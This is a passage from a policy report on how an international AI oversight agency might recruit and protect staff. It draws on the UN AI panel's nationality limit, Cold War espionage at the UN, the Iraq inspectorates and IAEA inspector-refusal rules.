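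Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov. Its delegate said Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including the state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. This objection was about his independence, which a nationality limit can't secure. Russia had only one member, and Ukraine would presumably have objected to him on a panel of any size.

The Group of 77 said that selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit while ensuring regional diversity. It recognised Guterres's efforts to include many regions and regretted that anyone had called a vote. A year earlier, it had demanded elected officers and a plenary of governments. It did not get most of the structure it wanted, but a geographically broad list seems to have been enough for it to accept the result.

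China's delegate spoke mainly about the panel's future work and wanted it to make capacity-building a "core issue" and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Mexico praised the list's balance of disciplines and regions, and Britain asked the members to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreements. The meeting record contains no complaint that the limit had kept out better scientists.

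### Whom the limit keeps out

Rahimi-Midani had warned in 2025 that the limit might exclude "world-class talent", especially people with two nationalities or several institutional ties. A panel that mirrored the field would have about 23 Chinese members and five Americans, based on the Carnegie Endowment's count of leading researchers by the country of their first degree. China therefore lost many more potential seats to the limit than the United States did. But no one had asked for a panel that mirrored the field. The panel also reviews research on jobs, schools and human rights, so it has little need for 23 Chinese machine-learning specialists.

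A more plausible loss is a particular person with a rare skill, such as a third American who has tested dangerous capabilities at a frontier company. The American places went to two distinguished professors, Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, who specializes in language and computing. None of the 40 profiles mentions a current job at OpenAI or Anthropic. The limit may not be the reason, since people at those companies might not have applied, or the UN might have preferred not to appoint them. Still, after choosing two Americans, the UN could not have added a third to fill a gap, because the resolution allows no exceptions.

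The resolution doesn't explain how to treat dual nationals, but in practice the UN seems to count only one nationality. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel, is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, but the UN lists her under the Philippines alone. If it had counted both, she would have been the third American and the list would have broken the limit. A second nationality can therefore help a candidate, because the UN can count her under whichever country has room. This means the limit excludes fewer qualified people, but it also makes the limit less effective at spreading seats across countries. The founders of an AI agency should decide in advance whether to count every nationality or only one, and who chooses which one counts.

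The resolution also allows the panel to "consult informally with external experts", of any nationality and in any number. In principle, a third American could contribute her knowledge without a seat. But in June 2026 the other co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told governments only that the panel might "potentially" set up a way to consult outsiders. Its first report was due less than two weeks later, according to the machine-generated transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Outside advice therefore can't have done much to make up for any missing expertise in that report.

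Even a good system of consultation would have limits. At the same meeting, Ressa described confidentiality arrangements and strict controls on who may see the panel's documents or attend its meetings. These protect the panel's independence, but outside experts can't correct a draft they can't see, and they have no say in the final wording. The European Union's delegate raised the opposite concern, asking how the panel would avoid bias in its dealings with outsiders. Publishing drafts for comment, along with the comments received, would address both problems better than private conversations.

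The panel's limit is 5 per cent of its seats, equivalent to a limit of 15 people at the 300-post agency. Yet the panel probably gave up much less than an agency would. It had about 65 applicants for each place, offered part-time work that people could do from home, and needed members who could judge research, most of whom didn't need experience running a frontier model. An agency seeking full-time evaluators would have none of these advantages.

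### The first report

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report at the start of July, with a full annual report to follow in 2027. Members split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety, and could read the other groups' drafts. Most attended two or three meetings a week. The panel met in person in Madrid in April and agreed that any member who still disagreed with a conclusion at the end could have the disagreement recorded in the report. No single member could block the report, and according to Bengio, nobody recorded a dissent.

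Ressa told governments that differences between nations were not the hardest part, and that scientists from every region had found it "remarkably easy to reach consensus" on most issues. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a diverse panel will split along national lines, but Ressa was describing a panel she co-chairs. She also acknowledged that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members may have agreed easily because the evidence was clear, or because they left out whatever would have divided them.

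In *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, Danish (April 2026) asked the panel to examine who profits from developing countries' data, whether those countries can use frontier models, and whether scattered international talks neglect their priorities. The panel's preliminary report addressed at least some of these questions. According to McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the report warned that computing power, data and engineering talent are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries", and that countries relying on foreign models may lose control over standards and safeguards.

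These passages fit what developing countries wanted, but they don't prove that the panel's geography produced them. Bengio had already stressed the concentration of power in June, and a much narrower group of experts could have reached the same conclusion. Ressa said that members from the "global majority" had pressed the panel to look for opportunities as well as risks. That is more direct evidence of an effect, but it again comes from her.

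McNeil argues that the report treats poor countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, and encourages them to adopt technology that will leave them dependent on the same companies. He also thinks the panel has not yet backed up its claim to be independent. According to McNeil, the report proposes a UN-backed Global AI Fund, even though Bengio had told governments that the panel would make no recommendations. None of these criticisms is about members' nationalities. Having members from 37 countries gives a critic little reason to stop suspecting that the panel favours large companies.

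Governments seem to care about having a national on the panel. At the June meeting, Poland's delegate was "happy and proud" that one member was Polish, and the United Arab Emirates and Brazil welcomed their own nationals' membership. Ressa had just told them that members' commitment was "not even to the countries we're from". Representation had won the panel some goodwill, but governments at the meeting still had questions. Uganda asked how the panel would use African data and expertise, and the European Union asked how it managed members' conflicts of interest when they had ties to technology companies.

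### Other ways to balance a panel

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned after hosting the AI Safety Summit in 2023. The 30 countries invited to the summit can each nominate someone to the report's advisory panel, as can the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. The nominees advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings at home. The scientists who write the report are a separate group, so a country's seat on the panel doesn't take up an author's place, and three or even thirty Americans can contribute.

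This arrangement puts fewer restrictions on expertise, but it gives governments less reason to feel that the report is theirs. About 160 UN members have no nominee, and the other members' nominees can only advise. In July 2025 Australia had still not nominated anyone. The weaker sense of ownership is probably acceptable for an assessment that needs the best available knowledge of frontier models, but the UN's approach is better suited to one meant to persuade 193 governments.

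The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a different rule. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel aims to draw about half of its experts from developing countries. This goal applies to the panel as a whole and does not limit the number from any one country, so the panel can appoint a third specialist from the same country if it needs one. It also publishes a list of the skills it lacks, which helps governments nominate people who have them.

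Twenty of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel are nationals of developing countries, if one includes China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The panel reached this balance without a numerical target. A goal of one-half could not have replaced the limit of two members per nationality, because without the limit the UN could have filled the developing countries' half largely with Chinese and Indian experts and the other half largely with Americans.

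The European Union's scientific panel on AI helps to enforce the EU's AI Act. It has up to 60 experts, with at least one and at most three from each participating country, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The minimum takes up about half of the places, and the rest can go to people with particular skills. The UN can't guarantee a place to each of 193 countries on a panel of 40, but it could guarantee each region a few places and require some of those members to live in the region. The General Assembly can reconsider the UN panel's terms at its 82nd session, which opens in 2027.

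## Keeping staff from rival powers independent of their governments

Ukraine objected to the Russian member of the UN's AI panel because of his ties to state institutions. Panel members review published research, so they have few secrets to reveal. An evaluator at the 300-post agency, however, might see an unreleased model and help decide whether its developer had broken the rules. Under the UN's formula, about a quarter of the agency's staff would be American or Chinese. Some of them would evaluate the other country's companies, and both governments would want to know what they found.

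A government could instruct one of its nationals on the staff to delay a test or soften a finding. It could instead ask her for information, and she could write an honest report on a model while also telling her government how to get round the model's safeguards. Or it could say nothing and rely on her knowing that it will control her career, her passport and perhaps her parents' lives when she goes home. Article 100's ban on instructions does little to stop unnoticed leaks and even less to help staff who are afraid.

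### American loyalty checks

In late 1952 a commission of jurists advised Secretary-General Trygve Lie that he could and should remove American staff who engaged in subversive activities against the United States. The State Department then proposed a screening system, which President Truman ordered on 9 January 1953, according to the department's *Circular airgram* (1953). The original text of *Executive Order 10422* (Truman Library) required a full FBI field investigation of every American on the UN's internationally recruited staff. Later amendments limited the full investigation to people with "derogatory" information in their government files. After investigation, a loyalty board advised whether there was reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the United States, and the Secretary of State passed its opinion to the UN.

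The checks might have caught an American working for Moscow. But they tested loyalty to the United States, while an international civil servant's duty is to the organisation. An American willing to take instructions from Washington could have passed easily. The checks also made American staff more dependent on their own government, because they could lose their jobs over its opinion of them.

Lie had meanwhile dismissed Americans who refused to answer a Senate subcommittee's questions about communist ties. In 1953 the UN Administrative Tribunal ruled for 11 of the 21 who appealed, and awarded them modest compensation. The United States objected to paying, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse. The court answered in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) that it could not. In any agency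 with one or two dominant contributors, those contributors should likewise be unable to overturn a staff ruling by withholding the money.

The screening continued for decades. David Ozonoff, an American doctor, wanted a six-month contract with WHO in 1970, and the US government took several months to investigate and clear him. When he applied again, WHO would not proceed until the government had checked him again. WHO had agreed to this procedure with the United States and apparently with no other country.

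Ozonoff sued and won. In *David Ozonoff, Plaintiff, Appellee, v. William P. Berzak, et al*, Judge Breyer (1984) held that the criteria, which included "advocacy of revolution", were so broad that applicants would avoid lawful political speech to protect their chances. The government argued that it was only giving WHO advice. Breyer replied that a finding of doubt would very probably keep an applicant from getting the job. An organisation in effect gives a government a veto when it won't appoint anyone without first hearing that government's opinion.

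The ruling might not protect an AI evaluator as well. Breyer stressed that Ozonoff was a doctor who wanted to fight disease, and that the government had identified no harm to national security from leaving him uninvestigated. It could identify many such harms if an American were about to examine an unreleased model. Even so, Breyer relied partly on an earlier case that protected workers in defence plants, so the criteria would still have to be narrow. The court did not decide whether a president may order such checks.

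### Soviet staff on loan

The Soviet Union controlled its nationals far more closely, mainly through secondment, in which a government or other employer lends an employee to an international organisation. The fullest public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies prepared. It counted 773 Soviet nationals across the UN system in 1984, including 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the IAEA, 59 at UNESCO and 51 at WHO.

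According to the committee, Moscow nominated Soviet citizens for UN jobs rather than having them apply, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved each nominee. The Soviet mission in the city where they worked gave them instructions, supervised them and evaluated them. They had to report every contact with foreigners, and once a year they estimated their post's value to the Soviet operation.

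They also handed their whole UN salary to a clerk at the mission, who gave them back a Soviet diplomat's pay plus 10 per cent. The committee estimated that this brought in $20 million a year. Other member states paid about 90 per cent of the salaries, so they subsidised the system.

The committee described several cases in which staff openly acted for their government. During a debate on the Congo in 1962, the most senior Soviet official in the Secretariat passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate. In the 1970s a UN librarian, whom the committee identified as an intelligence officer, offered an American military employee money for classified documents. At the IAEA, however, Soviet staff in the libraries and research offices had legitimate access to Western equipment, software and databases. They could learn something useful without unauthorized access, and so could an evaluator at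 an AI agency.

The committee estimated that about a quarter of the Soviet staff were intelligence officers. Senator William Roth told reporters that the number across the whole UN system was 200 out of 800, the same proportion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985). Nobody outside the intelligence agencies could check the estimate, and the agencies had an interest in a high figure. The general claim that the Soviet government controlled its nationals on the staff is more credible, because it was supported by a defector, Arkady Shevchenko, who had been the top Soviet official at the UN from 1973 to 1978. He wrote that every Soviet national who took the UN's oath had to commit perjury, according to the New York Times' *Spying at the U.N* (1985).

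Geographical distribution helped the Soviet Union to place its people. In 1957, the Assembly recommended more fixed-term contracts, the kind under which governments lent their officials, to make room for nationals of new member states. The committee also reported that Moscow sometimes deliberately kept its numbers below its entitlement, because an underrepresented state had a better claim to the posts it wanted. A state could still use this tactic under the UN's desirable ranges, which take no account of why its numbers are low. An agency with 60 frontier posts would be more vulnerable than the Secretariat, because a government could gain a great deal from two or three well-chosen posts.

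Roth wanted Soviet UN staff to face the same restrictions on travel within the United States as Soviet diplomats. The UN considered this a breach of a 1947 agreement, but Congress soon passed a version that also covered staff from other Soviet-bloc states and countries such as Libya, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*. The restrictions applied to all staff of the nationalities covered, including the three-quarters whom even American intelligence didn't class as spies.

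### The Yakimetz case

The case of Vladimir Yakimetz tested what happens when a seconded official breaks with the government that lent him. Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 on a five-year contract to revise Russian translations, and later moved to programme planning. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year and described him as on secondment from the Soviet government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service.

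His department head had already told him that he intended to ask for a further extension. An Assembly resolution also entitled staff with five years' good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a permanent post. But the UN barred him from its premises and let his contract lapse that December. An aide to the Secretary-General told the New York Times that an extension had needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused". The Secretary-General, however, told the Administrative Tribunal that there had been no legal obstacle and that he had given the case proper consideration, and the Tribunal accepted this.

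Yakimetz then had the case referred to the International Court of Justice. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 27 May 1987* (1987) reports that the judges held by 11 votes to 3 that the Tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. They did not retry the facts, so the opinion is weaker support for the UN's conduct than the vote suggests. The dissenters did look at the facts, and Judge Schwebel concluded that the Secretary-General had treated Soviet consent as decisive and so given that government a responsibility that was his alone. Judge Jennings objected that the Tribunal had taken the Secretary-General's word that he had considered Yakimetz properly, without asking for evidence.

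The dissenters have the better argument on independence, because a government that can end an official's UN career by withholding its consent can influence him without sending him instructions.

The case also raised the question of why an official's nationality matters. The Tribunal cited a "widely held belief" that staff who break their ties with their home country are no longer fit for UN employment, though the judges in The Hague noted that the Assembly had never adopted this view. Yakimetz knew as much about the Soviet Union after his asylum application as before it, so he had become less useful only if the purpose of hiring Soviet staff was to give their government someone it trusted. An AI agency would face the same question with a Chinese engineer who had broken with the Chinese government, and its founders should answer it in the treaty. The treaty could say that no government's consent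 is needed to renew or convert a contract, although governments might then lend fewer people.

### Two inspectorates in Iraq

The UN changed its approach to borrowed staff after a scandal in Iraq. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM began without an approved budget, so it relied on governments to lend and pay its experts. Many governments sent their best people at first and less experienced ones later, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC.

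Some of the borrowed technicians were spies. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), a Washington Post article based on unnamed officials and classified documents, reported that American intelligence services used UNSCOM for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In 1996 UNSCOM started sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio. The American technicians who built the relay stations hid antennas in them that intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders. The system's main designer worked for military intelligence, and at least two other technicians worked for the CIA. UNSCOM's two successive heads, a Swede and an Australian, were not told, though Gellman's sources said the CIA had informed their American deputy.

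UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation that listened to the Iraqi units hiding weapons from inspectors. Springer stresses in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the hidden antennas instead collected ordinary military traffic unrelated to UNSCOM's task. In January 1999, American officials had admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work, Lippman and Goshko (1999) report in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. After Gellman's article, the officials would neither confirm nor deny that the antennas existed.

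Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first head, doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart and should have noticed. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, denied knowing of such an operation. His spokesman had rejected an earlier report that he suspected UNSCOM of helping American intelligence, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). The details rest largely on anonymous sources, but they were specific, and the American government stopped issuing the flat denials it had made a few weeks earlier.

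Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying and had temporarily banned American inspectors. It was hiding weapons programmes, so it would have obstructed any inspectors, but the espionage gave it a good excuse. Inspections had stopped by the end of 1998.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Resolution 1284 called for staff from "the broadest possible geographical base" who would be international civil servants under Article 100. The organisational plan published the following April (United Nations, 2000) put most staff on UN contracts. The head of UNMOVIC could accept government-funded experts only in special circumstances.

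| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Mostly the lending governments | The UN |
| Geography | Expertise first, spread where possible | More weight on spread, with expertise still important |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for every inspector |
| Equipment | Mostly lent by governments | Mostly its own |
| Money | Donations and frozen Iraqi assets, then oil revenue from 1996 | Oil revenue from the start |
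| Time to prepare | Almost none | Nearly three years |

UNMOVIC had 43 core staff from 20 countries by late 2000 (United Nations, 2000). It added a roster of trained experts who kept their ordinary jobs and took short UN contracts when needed. The roster eventually held 350 people from more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *Iraq*. An AI agency could copy this arrangement for specialists who won't leave a company or university permanently, though someone who returns to an AI company after each inspection has a conflict of interest.

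UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for 111 days in 2002 and 2003 and carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Iraq did not keep them out of any site they asked to visit, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. They found no hidden stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and a later American-led search that lasted more than six times as long did not overturn their conclusions. UNMOVIC also rebutted American claims about mobile biological laboratories while the United States was preparing for war. That rebuttal is the best evidence of its independence, since critics had accused its predecessor, UNSCOM, of being under American influence.

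The reform contributed to a loss of experienced staff. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new posts. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. Some of this loss had little to do with contracts, because inspections had stopped more than a year earlier. But people who had made biological or chemical weapons in bulk, like people who have trained frontier models, were few and came from very few countries. When inspections resumed, UNMOVIC's field teams and its analysts competed for the same experienced staff.

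Some governments may also have liked the new rules because the rules could weaken inspections. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, was resisting Council members who wanted to please Iraq by keeping out experienced arms control professionals. A government that feared an AI evaluation could likewise demand "independence" to get evaluators who would miss things.

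UNMOVIC credited its broad mix of nationalities with making it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. That may be right, but UNMOVIC was judging its own design, and too much else had changed since UNSCOM. American and British forces were gathering nearby, the Council was briefly united, detection equipment had improved, and UNSCOM had already destroyed much of what there was to find. UNMOVIC also had years to prepare and inspected for only a few months, which left less time for mistakes. Comparing the two gives good reason to avoid borrowed staff and equipment, but it can't show how much the wider geographical spread contributed.

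### Stolen AI secrets and withheld passports

No intergovernmental agency has yet held secrets about frontier AI, so the nearest evidence comes from companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models while founding his own AI company in China.

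The case shows that an engineer with ordinary access can take valuable material from a company with far better security than a new agency would have. It is weaker evidence about governments. Ding was pursuing his own business, and although prosecutors argued that he also intended to benefit the Chinese state, that is different from a state sending an officer to spy. One conviction also doesn't show how common such theft is among the thousands of Chinese engineers at American AI companies.

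A government can influence who joins an international agency by deciding who may leave the country. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on working abroad. But if such limits covered jobs at an international agency, Beijing could choose which Chinese nationals worked there, almost as Moscow once did with Soviet nationals. Even if the agency advertised its jobs openly, only candidates Beijing approved could accept them.

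The agency could recruit from the many Chinese researchers who already live abroad, few of whom have gone back if they work at American institutions. They don't need an exit permit, but some have parents or siblings in China. Beijing might also complain, as Moscow could have done about Yakimetz, that they are Chinese only on paper. If the agency gave in, it would be letting a government define who represents it, but if it refused, China might withhold access to its data centres.

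The US government could also control American staff by reviving loyalty checks with narrower criteria, or by forbidding those who have held security clearances to share what they know. An American evaluator who hoped to work for the government again, or for a company with large government contracts, would have reason to be careful about her findings.

### Matching safeguards to dangers

Iraq showed why the agency should insist on direct contracts for evaluators and inspectors, which prevent a lending government from recalling someone in the middle of an investigation. The agency would need a secure budget to hire them. UNSCOM borrowed people largely because it lacked money, and AI companies could offer a poorly funded agency more skilled staff than most governments can. But direct contracts may not be enough to make staff independent. The Soviet staff had UN contracts and salaries and had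 taken the UN's oath. An official may worry more about what happens to her after her contract ends, when it no longer protects her.

To reduce pressure from home, the agency would have to offer staff a future that their governments don't control. Longer contracts would help, as would a right to compete for permanent posts and an agreement that the host country will let former staff and their families stay. However, keeping evaluators longer conflicts with the case for short contracts, which keep their skills current. The agency could resolve this by moving staff into training or policy work, instead of sending them home, once their frontier experience is out of date. These measures would not protect relatives who remain in the home country.

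Disclosure takes little effort and is worth having. Staff could declare who has paid them, whether they hold shares in AI companies, whether any employer has promised to take them back, and whether a government has asked them for a favour. An intelligence officer would lie, and the Senate committee described false backgrounds that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had prepared for its candidates. But a false declaration would give the agency grounds to dismiss the officer without proving espionage, and an honest official under pressure would have a routine way to report it.

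Mixed-nationality teams work best at preventing governments from instructing their nationals on staff. If an American, a Brazilian and a Korean must all sign a finding, one government can't easily change it. Managers and the staff they supervise should also be of mixed nationality. At the UN, Soviet supervisors could release intelligence officers from their ordinary duties because they ran whole sections of Soviet staff. Mixed teams don't stop leaks, and may make them more likely, since each new nationality on a team gives another government someone to approach. They also don't remove national habits of thought. According to UNMOVIC, most of UNSCOM's advisory commissioners echoed their countries' political views, even though they served as individuals.

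The agency should decide for itself whom to trust, but it can't do all the vetting alone because it has no police files or intelligence service. It could invite any member state to submit evidence about any candidate within a fixed time, and show the candidate as much of it as possible before deciding. The time limit would stop a government from blocking an appointment by staying silent, as the American checks could. Governments would often refuse to reveal how they knew something, and the agency would have to give their warnings less weight in those cases, so it would sometimes hire the wrong person.

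These measures all depend on a person's circumstances, but some governments would prefer a simpler test based on nationality. That test is unfair to most of the people it excludes, and it misses spies from other countries. The Senate committee wrote that the KGB recruited agents from third countries through the UN, citing Arne Treholt, a Norwegian diplomat accused of meeting his KGB handler in the UN library. In Iraq, the spies were American technicians, and the United States was giving UNSCOM more help than any other country. An agency that watched only its Chinese staff would have missed both Treholt and the technicians.

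Nationality matters because some governments have much more power over their citizens abroad than others. But the agency can assess that power directly by asking who holds the candidate's passport, who can end her career, and where her family lives. A Canadian with parents in Shanghai might be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has settled in Toronto. These questions would still affect people with ties to China more than others, so the agency should first use the answers to decide what protection to offer, and refuse the appointment only if no protection would be enough.

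## Restricting access to secrets and sites by nationality

An agency can recruit widely and still keep certain documents from staff of certain nationalities, or leave those staff out of a team that visits a particular site. Nuclear inspectors have worked under both restrictions for decades. The restrictions can make wide recruitment easier, since a government has less reason to object to an official from a rival power who will never see its secrets. The drawback is that the agency then assigns some of its most important work by nationality.

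### Who saw Libya's bomb drawings

IAEA inspectors mostly count and measure nuclear material, and very few of them know how to design a weapon. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France may have nuclear weapons, and they promise not to help other countries make them. Showing a bomb design to an inspector from Brazil or Japan could break that promise. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who inspected for the IAEA in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, concludes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that any inspectors cleared to see weapon information will have to come from the five nuclear-weapon states.

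In December 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme and revealed that it had a full set of drawings for a bomb, supplied from Pakistan. Two IAEA inspectors, Kelley and a French weapons engineer, had one day to examine them. The IAEA didn't want to keep the drawings because it couldn't store them securely, so they went to the United States and Britain but remained IAEA property. VOA's *Libya Hands Over Nuclear Weapons Design to UN* (2004) reported in January that the drawings were under seal in Washington, where American experts would open them in front of UN officials.

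The two inspectors used what they had seen to work out which machine tools, explosives and other equipment Libya would have needed, then visited about 20 sites to look for them. This was a sensible way to use a secret, since colleagues of other nationalities could probably have worked from a list of machine tools, which isn't a bomb design. In practice, the pair did the weapons inspections themselves, in about 30 working days between them.

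This arrangement gave IAEA staff unequal access to the drawings, which affected the findings. Kelley writes that inspectors typically come from more than 100 states without nuclear weapons, and none of them could check the judgement about the drawings. The two inspectors who had seen the drawings could not fully explain it either, because secrecy rules forbade them to confirm or deny that the drawings were accurate. They reported only that the parts were arranged in a way consistent with an implosion weapon. Kelley also recalls that the two were in the American ambassador's office in Vienna when they were told to give the drawings to the United States, and that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, was in the room. Although they worked for the IAEA, their access depended on clearances that their own governments could withdraw.

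The five nuclear-weapon states weren't treated equally either. Kelley cites a news report describing the drawings as Chinese, but neither inspector came from China or Russia.

Most of these details depend on the memory of one participant, Kelley, because the IAEA kept few records of its weapons inspections in Libya. The agency's final report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), fits Kelley's account of the outcome. It found no sign that Libya had worked on an actual weapon and concluded that the country could not design or make the components.

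Restricting secrets to these five states hasn't always kept them safe. The IAEA's inspectors in Iraq never released the country's full weapons declaration, because parts of it could have helped a bomb-maker. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office published a draft of the declaration, including information on bomb design, on its website, and the IAEA's Iraq office had to ask for its removal. Kelley also reports that some inspectors in Iraq showed classified documents to Iraqi officials to speed up the work.

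The United States used a different rule for the photographs its U-2 aircraft took over Iraq. It gave them to the IAEA's team on condition that they were kept in a safe, never copied, and shown only to people who needed them for their work. Permanent IAEA staff and visiting weapons experts had the same access. Restricting information by task is fairer than restricting it by nationality, and it also limits how many people could leak it. But pictures of Iraqi buildings were much less sensitive than a bomb design, and governments may not accept such a rule for their most sensitive secrets.

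### How a state refuses an inspector

Governments can also keep out individual inspectors. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, included in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires the agency to get the state's consent for each one. The Director General sends the inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state doesn't have to give a reason for refusing and can withdraw its consent later. The IAEA must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can ask the IAEA's Board to act. States that have signed the additional protocol, a later agreement that gives the IAEA stronger inspection powers, must object within three months or the inspector is accepted automatically.

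States have this veto over inspectors' nationality because they agree to be inspected. Iraq had no say after 1991 because it had lost a war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also let states object to named inspectors, but limit when they can do so. Each treaty's secretariat circulates a list of inspectors, and a state accepts everyone on it unless it objects in writing within 30 days. The state may also object to someone later, but after it receives notice of an inspection, it can't remove anyone named to that team.

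When one member demands an inspection of another, both treaties also bar nationals of either country from the inspection team. The requesting country may seek to send an observer, who is not a team member. This rule treats both sides alike and excludes only the nationals with the most obvious conflict of interest. It can still keep good people off a team, because the requesting country may well be the one that knows most about the suspected activity. The rule has had no real test, because by the end of 2025 no state had used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections and the test ban treaty had not entered into force.

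### Iran's refusals

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to accept between 130 and 150 IAEA inspectors and to "generally allow" those from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The deal didn't expressly ban inspectors from other countries, but it left Iran free to refuse them, whatever their knowledge of centrifuges or record as inspectors. They included Americans, who are the largest national group on the IAEA's professional staff, and Canadians, whose government had broken off relations in 2012.

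Iran later excluded inspectors even from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. In September 2023 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced that Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several inspectors. He said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, including people with rare knowledge of uranium enrichment. Press reports identified them as French and German. Iran's foreign ministry linked the decision to criticism of Iran by the United States, Britain, France and Germany at that week's meeting of the IAEA's Board. Grossi condemned the withdrawals as unprecedented but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement allowed them.

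The IAEA could propose replacements, but not people who had watched the same enrichment plants for years. A state can therefore weaken inspections without refusing them altogether, by rejecting the best inspectors and using their nationality as a political excuse.

Since then, access has become a much bigger problem than the choice of inspectors. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November its inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites but to none of those attacked, and that it had been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium for five months. After new American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026, the agency stopped almost all safeguards work in the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. While that continues, a better rule on nationality would do little to bring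 inspectors back.

### Four things an AI agency would have to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Few inspectors would need the weights, because an evaluator can usually test a model by sending it questions while the weights stay on the company's computers. Some tests, however, require examining the model's internal workings.

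Training methods are harder to protect because people can remember them after they leave. An inspector who examines how a company organised a large training run might learn something that would save a competitor months of work. Security arrangements are hard to protect for the same reason, since she would see many of them just by walking through the building. The agency could send different people to examine the chips and the locks, so that no single inspector learned enough to help a thief.

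Dangerous test results are the most awkward case, because the agency's own evaluators would produce them. An evaluator who discovers how to bypass a model's safeguards already knows the secret, so the agency can only control whom she tells. It would need to decide in advance whether to warn the company first or warn every member government at once, including those that might use the discovery to attack someone.

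The nuclear rule would transfer badly to AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, but no treaty settles which countries may have frontier AI. A rule that only nationals of AI powers may see AI secrets would favour whichever countries were ahead when the founders wrote it. It would also reserve the most sensitive work for Americans and Chinese, whose governments are the least willing to trust each other.

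### When showing something counts as exporting it

American law already restricts what foreigners may see inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. The release therefore requires a licence if sending the same technology to that country would. The rule is set out in *§ 734.13 Export*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its researchers, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as forms of release.

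The rule does not depend on nationality alone. If a person has two foreign citizenships, the more recent one generally counts, according to BIS's *Deemed exports FAQs*, so an Indian engineer who becomes British is treated as British. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could see controlled technology that a visiting inspector from Britain might need a licence to see. The separate American rules on military technology are stricter and also take account of country of birth, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*.

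Until June 2026 the rule had little effect on users of AI models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary. The Trump administration then decided not to enforce them. The department had also advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the customer didn't receive the underlying technology or source code.

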